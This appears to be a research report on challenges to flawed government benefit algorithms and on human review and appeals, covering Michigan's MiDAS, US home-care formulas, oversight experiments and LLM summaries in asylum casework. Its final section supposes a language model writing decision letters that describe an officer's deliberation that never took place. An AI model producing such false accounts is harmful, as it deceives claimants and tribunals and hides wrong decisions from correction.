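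In May 2026 the home affairs minister decided that a discrimination test the commission had designed for public bodies would remain voluntary, although parliament had asked for it to be compulsory. In *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, Beckerman (2026) asked the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling. In a ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government postponed its answer until its response to the commission's final report.

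DUO is developing a new system to detect misuse of the grant. Cursor reports that independent reviewers will examine it before DUO uses it. The reviewers can test how the system selects students of different origins if the statistics office links the data again. To find out whether any difference in selection reflects a difference in actual misuse, they will need a larger random sample than DUO has drawn before.

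## Comparisons across many contested systems

An audit can show that a system flags the wrong people, but not what makes an agency abandon it. Amsterdam dropped its model after a bad trial, while Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept one even though its own analysis had found disparities. Researchers have to compare many disputes to learn which kinds of pressure work, and three studies have done so.

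Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, collected campaigns against algorithms from research articles, databases of AI incidents, web searches and conversations with activists and academics. They chose 40 from a range of fields, each with enough of a public record to reconstruct a timeline. Organisations had abandoned the algorithm in 24 of them. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, narrowed 87 candidates to 43 disputes in which identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation. Both sets range well beyond government and include chatbots, facial recognition and hiring software. Only five of Johnson's 40 cases concern benefits.

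*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compiles 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, 30 of them involving government benefits. It records whether the people challenging each system had obtained evidence of how it worked, and whether they won.

At least 16 of Pi's 43 disputes are also among Johnson's 40, and three American home-care formulas, from Arkansas, Idaho and Missouri, appear in both sets and in Stewart's. The Dutch childcare scandal is in Pi's and Stewart's sets, and Robodebt is only in Stewart's. Where the studies reach similar conclusions, this is partly because they share cases.

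### From discovery to shutdown

Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases. In discovery, people learn that an algorithm exists or does harm, and in diagnosis they gather evidence about it. In dissemination they involve the press and the public, and in dialogue they argue with the organisation. The fifth phase is a decision to repair, keep or abandon the algorithm. In the last phase, called death, the organisation winds the algorithm down and the people harmed seek redress. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

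In most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm already in use, it did not reconsider the decisions the algorithm had produced. Similarly, in Pi's case table, 16 of the 43 disputes led the organisation to abandon the system, but only 7 brought compensation or a reversed decision for the people affected.

Most organisations in Johnson's set that abandoned an algorithm chose to do so, sometimes quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. When a court or regulator had to force the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Nobody needs to sue an agency that gives way to bad publicity, so courts mostly get the agencies that refuse, and the longer delays don't mean that courts are a poor route.

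Several of the factors that Johnson and colleagues identify put benefit claimants at a disadvantage. Companies abandoned consumer products sooner than governments abandoned systems that judge people, because customers usually know they are dealing with software and can stop using it. A company can also switch off a chatbot without replacing it, whereas an agency that stops using a formula to allocate care must find another way to allocate it. Britain was able to withdraw its algorithmic A-level exam grades within about a week in 2020 because teachers' assessments were available.

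Pi and colleagues count such alternatives among five factors that shape the outcome. The others are harm that people can trace to a particular body, coalitions and publicity, enforceable law, and the way challengers frame their demands. They argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

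Their table allows a rough check on how much tangible harm matters. People directly affected took part in 26 of the disputes, and 9 of those (35%) led to the system being abandoned, compared with 7 of the other 17 (41%). But 6 of the 26 brought compensation or a reversed decision, compared with 1 of the 17. These differences could easily be due to chance, though they fit Pi's view that clear harm to individuals mainly helps to win remedies for individuals.

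Neither study counts how often each factor was present when campaigns succeeded and when they failed. Johnson and colleagues derived their list of factors largely by comparing quick withdrawals with slow ones, so it is a better guide to how quickly a system is withdrawn than to whether a campaign succeeds.

Sources disagree even about outcomes. Johnson and colleagues mention Missouri's home-care formula when explaining how early publicity can lead officials to abandon an algorithm before it does harm. Pi and colleagues list it as repaired and report that Missouri had switched to it by October 2024. Stewart lists the dispute as ongoing.

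### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. The state later acknowledged that it had automatically imposed large penalties and that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michiganders falsely accused of jobless fraud to share in $20M settlement* (2024).

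One source of error resembled income averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

Many of the accused had little chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The agency also had a financial reason not to check its accusations too closely. SBAM, a Michigan business association, reports in *UIA To Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

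The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 but did not immediately reopen the old ones. In February 2016 the auditor reported that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. Local journalists kept covering the story, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a review. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) quotes Levin crediting the station's reporters with helping to "unearth this". In December 2016 the agency announced that it had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them.

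Levin then called for a review of the rest. The agency's parent body published the final results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover the cases in which nobody had appealed:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

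Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The widely quoted 93% applies only to the first batch. The agency wrote that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal rate therefore measures false accusations of dishonesty, not how many people owed nothing. It is much like the Dutch figure of 94%, the share of negligence labels that the government later found unjustified.

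The agency reversed a smaller share of the cases that an investigator had handled, though still almost half. The figures can't show how much the investigators helped, because the cases the computer referred to them may have been different to begin with.

The agency set out to refund $20.8 million. A class action begun in 2015 also sought damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022 that the falsely accused could seek money from the state. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced the settlement's final approval in January 2024.

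More than 3,000 people shared the $20 million settlement, an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees, according to their lawyers' notice, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. But Michigan's unemployment agency estimated that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covered only people whom the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had seized, without giving them a chance to be heard, so people who had been accused of fraud but had never paid got nothing.

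### How lawyers opened two home-care formulas

Michigan's agency held the evidence and eventually reviewed it under political pressure, but in Arkansas and Idaho lawyers had to obtain the evidence from the agency. Arkansas and Idaho both used formulas to limit home care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities.

Arkansas introduced its formula, called RUGS, in 2016 to set how many hours of care each person received. Nearly half of recipients had their hours cut sharply, and no official could explain why. One recipient wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. Officials defended the formula as more objective than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours.

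Legal aid lawyers sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that their clients first had to use up the agency's own appeals. Discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, then revealed that the algorithm assigned too few hours and ignored certain medical conditions. An expert who has the formula can check whether it ignores a condition by entering the same person with and without it and seeing if the hours change, but a patient without the formula knows only that her hours fell.

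A federal court ruled that Arkansas had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and a state court invalidated the algorithm. The state replaced it with another tool in 2019. A settlement ended the litigation in 2023 and required the state to explain future cuts in detail. Three plaintiffs received $460,000, but hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation.

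In 2012, the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the formula Idaho used to set the budgets of people with disabilities. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that people could not meaningfully contest a cut without knowing how the state had calculated it. The lawsuit made the formula public, and the court found it arbitrary and unconstitutional.

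The legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts, and its lawyers worked 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one lawyer. Under a 2017 settlement, people whose budgets the formula had cut kept their original budgets, and the state promised a new tool and better appeal rights. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt over its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The reforms were still incomplete in 2026, 14 years after the lawsuit began.

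Testing was much easier in Missouri, because the state published its proposed home-care formula for comment. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses, who filled in the new assessment for 1,200 patients. The researchers could then estimate who would lose care before anybody did. They found that the formula contained logical errors and would cut off a large group of residents. The state delayed introducing it, and by late 2024 fewer people had lost coverage than first projected.

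### Did access to evidence decide the outcome?

Stewart argues that people need testable evidence more than an explanation. A claimant who learns her risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision, but she cannot check the score or see whether a correction would change it. Stewart counts a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system (93%), and in 1 of the 11 where they had none (9%).

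The quality of the agency's or company's explanation made no visible difference. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. Among the benefits cases that had ended, challengers won all 20 in which they had access to evidence and one of the three in which they did not. That one was in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

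Stewart calls these results "diagnostic rather than causal" and gives several reasons for caution. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and they may drop a case once the records show nothing wrong. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. A strong case could therefore lead to both access and victory, even if the access did not affect the outcome.

The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims remained general, so a well-argued case was more likely to count as one with access. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and challengers without access lost 10 times according to one table and 12 according to another. More than half of the 28 cases without access were still running.

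Some of the benefits cases also fit the argument badly. Stewart lists Robodebt as a success with full access, but the Royal Commission obtained its documents about three years after the government had given up averaging. In the Dutch childcare case, the highest court dropped the all-or-nothing rule before the Data Protection Authority reported on the risk score. In both countries, much of the evidence came out too late to stop the practice. Michigan counts as a success because of the 2024 settlement, although the agency had stopped its automated accusations in 2015.

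Stewart also records full access for SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, although the government never disclosed its risk model. If SyRI counts as a case without access, challengers won two of the four benefits cases without access, rather than one of three.

Access was therefore associated with success, but Stewart's figures do not show that access was the cause. The home-care cases make a causal role plausible, since the Arkansas lawyers could hardly have shown what the formula left out without seeing it. But in SyRI, and partly in Idaho, challengers won because the government would not disclose how its system worked. Those challengers needed a legal rule that counted secrecy against the government.

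### The failures nobody caught

A system usually gets into these collections because somebody complained in public. Pi and colleagues searched an incident database for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", so their cases predictably feature protests and lawsuits. Johnson and colleagues needed public sources, often news reports, to build their timelines. Faults that staff quietly repaired, or that nobody noticed, leave no such public record.

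Suppose that 100 eligibility systems each have a serious fault. The numbers are invented:

| What happens | Systems | Would researchers find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge, and the agency stops | 15 | Yes |
| Public challenge, but the system continues | 10 | Yes |
| Challenge fails without attracting attention | 25 | No |
| Staff fix the fault quietly | 20 | No |
| Nobody notices | 30 | No |

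Researchers would find 25 systems and see that public pressure had stopped 15 of them, a success rate of 60%, the same as Johnson's 24 out of 40. In fact, challengers won only 15 of their 50 challenges, or 30%, and stopped 15 of the 100 faulty systems.

The researchers would also conclude that agencies correct themselves only when courts or journalists force them to, although in this example staff fixed more faults than outsiders did. The bias overstates how much courts and the press correct and understates how much agencies' own checks do. The example shows the direction of the error but not its size, because the real proportions are unknown.

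Michigan provides a real count of the same kind. People appealed 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period and did not appeal the other 62,784. A study of the appeals alone would have covered about 7% of the cases, and appeals would have looked like a very effective remedy because judges upheld so few of the fraud findings they reviewed. When the agency later went back through its files, it reversed roughly 44,000 findings, all in cases that had not been appealed.

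Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases favour high-profile disputes, but argue that their purpose was to explore recurring patterns. This is a good defence of their catalogue of the ways organisations resist, which includes denying responsibility, playing down harm, claiming trade secrets and delaying reforms. Idaho's trade-secret claim, for example, is worth knowing about even if such claims are rare. The argument is a weaker defence of their conclusions about which factors decide success, because campaigns that failed unnoticed may have had the same factors.

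A better comparison would start from a list of systems rather than a list of scandals. Researchers could draw a random sample of government algorithms, for instance from the 370 in the Netherlands whose risk classification Algorithm Audit examined, and follow each one for several years whether or not anyone complained. They would also need to check a random sample of each system's decisions to find faults that nobody had noticed.

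## Experiments and surveys on reviewers and on people who appeal

When nobody outside an agency notices a fault in its software, the people it harms depend on an official overruling the output before it takes effect, or on appealing afterwards. Review by officials works only if they can recognise wrong outputs and are willing to reject them, and an appeal requires people to realise that a decision was wrong and take the trouble to challenge it.

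### Do officials defer to the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may approve a wrong flag or miss an obvious problem because the software didn't flag it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the software more readily when its advice fits a stereotype. An official who distrusts foreigners might accept a high risk score for a foreign applicant but question the same score for a Dutch applicant.

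In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on government algorithms must take such biases seriously. They had tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people read a prediction about a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second, so the experiment showed no sign of automation bias.

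The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually careful. The experiments suggest that people do not defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but participants may have deferred too much to both.

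Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found a subtler influence. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate.

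The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Those who decided without a model tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic one discriminated against women. But even when a model clearly rated one applicant higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Reviewers can therefore often disagree with a biased tool and still make more biased decisions than they would have without it.

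Reviewers also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets from the West Point military academy, both groups rejected correct advice from an algorithm significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed advice when it was wrong.

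### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models pose a harder problem for reviewers than risk scores do, because they give a fluent answer to a specific question. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how such answers affect 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set how many suggestions were wrong.

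The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57%, and those with the most accurate ones scored 76%. Even the least accurate chatbots therefore helped on average, but they also did a good deal of harm. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare caseworkers' accuracy with a correct suggestion, a wrong one and none. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need to do more good than harm.

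| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Caseworkers got few of the hard questions right on their own, so almost any chatbot improved their accuracy. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion led many of them to answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right, and a correct suggestion helped little. Only four of the questions were easy, so the 81% figure is rough. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the study's questions correctly.

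These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims. The officials who decide claims have more training in the food stamp rules and deal with fewer programmes, so they would probably find more of the questions easy. If so, they would gain less from a good chatbot than the caseworkers did and lose more from its mistakes.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, or practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. As a result, they also missed out on good advice, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even with a chatbot that was always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest showing caseworkers the relevant passage of the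 rules so that they can check the answer. That might help if caseworkers have time to read it, but in the experiment they spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question.

### Green's argument against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green makes two objections to all three approaches.

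Most research suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of how an algorithm works can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

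The second objection is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty system look safe. An agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to justify, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line official who had no say in the design. Green's example is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, on condition that they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway.

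Green opposes leaving decisions to software alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned form of human review works. He also proposes that the public be able to examine and approve this justification before the agency uses the system. He thinks the agency should improve or drop a tool that officials would often need to override.

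The best evidence against Green's first objection comes from child protection, where social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that sometimes displayed the wrong risk score for a child. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this study but sets it against others in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite later research, which found that workers reduced the same tool's racial bias by overriding it.

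Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a working agency, with a sample of 4,681. About 170 social workers in one American county met in teams of about five to discuss each report. For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Teams looked up the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

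Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the tool saved them some searching through a family's history, so they could give more attention to what had changed. Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because letting the algorithm make the decisions was neither legal nor practical.

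Green's first objection is therefore too sweeping. People can add something to an algorithm, at least when they have information it lacks, discuss the case with colleagues and are free to disagree with it. The trial is weaker evidence about faulty systems, because its score predicted harm well, and the Allegheny study is more relevant to those. Green's second objection is largely unaffected, because a law that only requires an official to be involved creates none of these conditions. Robodebt's manual step had none of them, since staff had to accept the average as proof.

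### Quotas and managers

Most experiments on reviewers use vignettes, short invented cases that participants judge on a screen. Vignettes are good at isolating one influence, such as a person's ethnic background or whether advice comes from a computer. But participants usually have all the relevant information, no backlog, and nobody to answer to if they disagree with the software. By contrast, a British visa officer had to decide 75 green-rated applications a day and justify approving a red one to a superior.

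Time pressure and accountability probably change the results of these experiments. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people relied more on software when they were under time pressure and less when they had to account for their decisions. An office can apply both at once, and accountability helps only if officials have to answer for wrong decisions. If they have to explain only their disagreements with the software, they have a reason to agree with it.

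*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, in which analysts randomly received lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Adding a suggested completion date to a case raised the on-time rate by about 4 points. The experiment measured speed, not the quality of decisions. In a benefits office, a deadline that makes officials work faster might also make them check less.

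Loyalty to an employer also matters. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of their professionals after the experiment, and those interviewed said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. An experiment with an invented employer can hardly test that loyalty. Researchers have begun to vary the setting as well as the advice. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, assigns participants to scenarios with different management styles, including a bureaucratic and a participatory one. However, participants read about a manager rather than working for one who sets their targets.

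Reliance can also change over months of use. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, points out that people may rely on a tool less if it starts raising more false alarms. An official who has cleared 50 wrongly flagged claimants in a row may stop taking flags seriously, or decide that clearing claimants is a waste of time. A vignette experiment with a dozen cases is too short to show either change.

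Observing real offices reveals some of what vignettes miss. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but took notice of extreme ones. An average rate of agreement would hide this pattern. Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect data for the algorithms and then repair the disruption the algorithms caused, under time pressure and with few resources. That work leaves less time for checking outputs. Such studies cannot show what the same workers would have decided without the software.

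### The cost of appealing

Appeals rely on the person with the least time and information to get a mistake corrected. The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for what people bear in dealing with the state, and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Someone who wants to appeal against a refusal has to find out that they can and what the rules say, then fill in forms, gather evidence and perhaps take a day off work for a hearing. They may also feel ashamed, or fear that the agency will look more closely at their other payments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "algorithmic burdens" when discussing what algorithms add to people's dealings with government.

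These burdens do not fall equally on everyone. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the closure of US Social Security Administration offices that had helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, and the effect was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. The study concerns first applications, but an appeal usually requires more paperwork and confidence, so it probably discourages the same people.

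Many people do not appeal even when the procedure should be simple. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users about the moderation of their content. Only 230 had appealed, and many of them ran into difficulties, such as receiving no instructions or no reply. The survey is only a loose guide to how people act when they have lost their income. Benefit claimants have more reason to appeal than users who stood to lose a post or an account, but appealing is often much harder for them.

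### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Official figures from several programmes show few appeals and high success rates. The inspector general of the American health department reported in 2018 that patients and care providers had appealed only about 1% of refusals by the private insurers that run part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The insurers reversed 75% of the appealed refusals. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' statistics on its main disability benefit show that in recent years claimants have taken fewer than one in ten decisions to a tribunal and won most of the hearings. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal. The British rate is a share of all decisions, including awards that nobody would dispute, so the rate among people with a good case must be higher.

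Neither set of figures shows how many wrongly refused people appealed, because nobody has reviewed all the unchallenged decisions. Michigan came close to such a review when its unemployment agency reopened its old fraud cases. Even if every appeal there had succeeded, appeals would account for only about one in ten of the fraud findings that judges or the agency overturned. This is weak evidence of how willing people were to appeal, since many had never received proper notice.

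Robodebt is a more extreme case, in which claimants won roughly one tribunal case over income averaging for every 880 people who eventually received refunds. Some people had their debts reduced without going to the tribunal, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

Appeals can have a high success rate even when few wrong decisions are corrected. Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Eighty of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 20 whom the agency was right to refuse. The tribunal decides every case correctly, so 80% of appeals succeed, but 920 of the 1,000 wrong refusals stand, a correction rate of 8%. The agency could also truthfully say that the tribunal had overturned only 1.6% of its refusals.

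Now suppose the agency explains its refusals clearly and lets people appeal by phone. Appeals come from 400 people it wrongly refused and 600 it rightly refused. The success rate drops to 40%, although five times as many people get the money they are owed. A minister who saw only the success rate might conclude that the agency's decisions had improved, or that people were abusing the appeal system.

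The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about the use of AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of it than other people. Those who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Most officials who design appeal procedures do not live on the benefits they administer, so they may well overestimate recipients' trust too and mistake a lack of complaints for satisfaction.

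Green objects to a right to human review for a similar reason: people have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or the means to do so. Easier appeals would reduce that problem without removing it. When an agency reopens its own files, as Michigan's did, the people it has wronged do not have to appeal, or even know that they could.

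## More capable AI inside the deciding agency

British officials who decide asylum claims can now read an AI-written summary of the applicant's interview, the transcript of which can run to 50 pages or more. A second Home Office tool uses the department's policy notes to answer officials' questions about the applicant's country. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and that the Home Office had fully rolled out both by April 2026.

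An official who thinks a risk score is wrong can overrule it, but she may not notice that an AI-written summary has left out a threat the applicant described, and may refuse the claim as a result. EIN quotes a legal opinion that makes this point, arguing that the tools "create new text", whereas a search engine would only organise the sources.

### Trials in asylum and benefits offices

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots run from May to December 2024. Caseworkers who had a summary took 23 minutes, or 32%, less than a comparison group to review the transcript. Those with the policy tool spent 37 minutes less per case looking for information. Caseworkers logged these times themselves. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that their quality was about the same with and without the tools.

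That comparison provides little evidence about the effect of faulty summaries, because technical specialists first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers now don't have to check the software's text against the transcript. If the failure rate hasn't changed since the pilot, 9% of summaries would still be faulty, though it may have fallen.

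The pilot summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left references out to keep the tool simple. To check a summary, a caseworker had to search the transcript, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

In a written answer to parliament titled *Asylum*, a minister (Norris, 2026) defended the summary tool as an aid that nobody can use to decide a claim. None of the caseworkers interviewed in the pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But a trial in Colorado shows that users' impressions of such tools are weak evidence.

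For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the state's unemployment agency. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an examiner sends them both further questions. The researchers built software that suggested topics and drafted the questions, then tested it on real past claims. Examiners liked the software, and the results were much better than those in the agency's old files. But examiners in the trial who worked without the software did equally good work in the same time. An agency that compared the results only with its old files would have credited the software with the whole improvement. The examiners may instead have improved because people take more care in a trial than on an ordinary working day.

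Tests on benefit rules have also had mixed results. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found that public chatbots often risked giving confident but wrong answers about food stamps and Medicaid. The caseworker chatbot that Gosciak and colleagues studied answered 85% of all their questions correctly, but only 76% to 82% of those in the sets that caseworkers saw. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that such a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, but that caseworkers tended to use it less as a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles went on.

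Judgements about whom to help first may be even harder for AI. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households with service providers' actual decisions, and concluded that the results cast serious doubt on replacing those officials with models.

The newest models are far more capable than the ones in these trials, so the accuracy figures understate what an agency could now achieve. But agencies are slow to adopt new models. The Home Office completed its rollout in 2026 with a model from 2024, and Colorado's privacy rules limited the researchers to models that ran on the agency's own systems.

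### Fifty errors with nothing in common

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with a formula that is wrong for 10,000 people, and 5% of them appeal. A tribunal gets 500 appeals about the same mistake, and a lawyer with a few of them can see the pattern and bring a test case. The agency then replaces the formula with a language model that is wrong in only 1,000 cases. The model overlooks a payslip in one file, misreads a date in another and confuses two children in a third. At the same appeal rate, the tribunal now gets 50 appeals, each about a different mistake.

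| | One wrong formula | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| People wronged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 50 |
| Still wronged if each appeal fixes one case | 9,500 | 950 |
| Still wronged after a successful test case | 0 | About 950 |

The figures in the table are calculated as if every appeal succeeds and the agency repays everyone after a test case. When errors are scattered, a ruling about one person's payslip doesn't help the other 950, so correction is much weaker, though far fewer people need it.

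Which system leaves more people wronged depends on how likely a test case is to succeed. If that probability is p, the wrong formula leaves 9,500 × (1 − p) people wronged on average. When p is 0.9, this equals the language model's 950, so the language model does better unless a test case is at least 90% likely to put everything right. If the model had only halved the number of errors, to 5,000, the break-even probability would be 50%. This calculation ignores the years that a test case can take.

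Scattered errors are therefore a serious objection to a system that is only slightly more accurate, but a weak one if the system is ten times more accurate. A claimant who is still wronged may take little comfort in this, because she has lost the chance that somebody else's lawsuit will help her, and an agency that is right 99% of the time may be less inclined to believe her.

A language model may repeat the same error across many cases. If every caseworker in a city uses the same chatbot and its answers wrongly exclude cash gifts from income, they will all make the same mistake. The Colorado software may have made examiners' work more consistent, which is good for fairness but also makes them more likely to make the same errors. Such errors would be easier to challenge in a test case, if someone collected enough cases to notice them.

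### Reasons written by a machine

For many claimants, the decision letter is the agency's only explanation for refusing them. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes interviews with food stamp applicants who struggled to understand these letters, could not check how the agency had calculated their benefit, and did not understand that they could challenge the amount. They hoped that language models would explain decisions more clearly.

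A clear letter can also hide a bad decision. In the Australian jobseeker cancellations, no officer had considered whether to cancel, and the agency sent a template letter. A language model could instead have written a letter stating that an officer had considered the missed morning appointment, the person's arrival that afternoon and their previous record, and had found cancellation appropriate. The letter would have been false, but it would have contained everything the law required, and a tribunal would have had little reason to doubt it.

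But specific reasons give a claimant something to disprove. If the agency writes that she earned A$1,000 in the first fortnight of June, she can answer with a payslip. A template with no figures is hard to answer. Machine-written reasons are most harmful when they describe deliberation that never took place, because the claimant has no document to show that it didn't.

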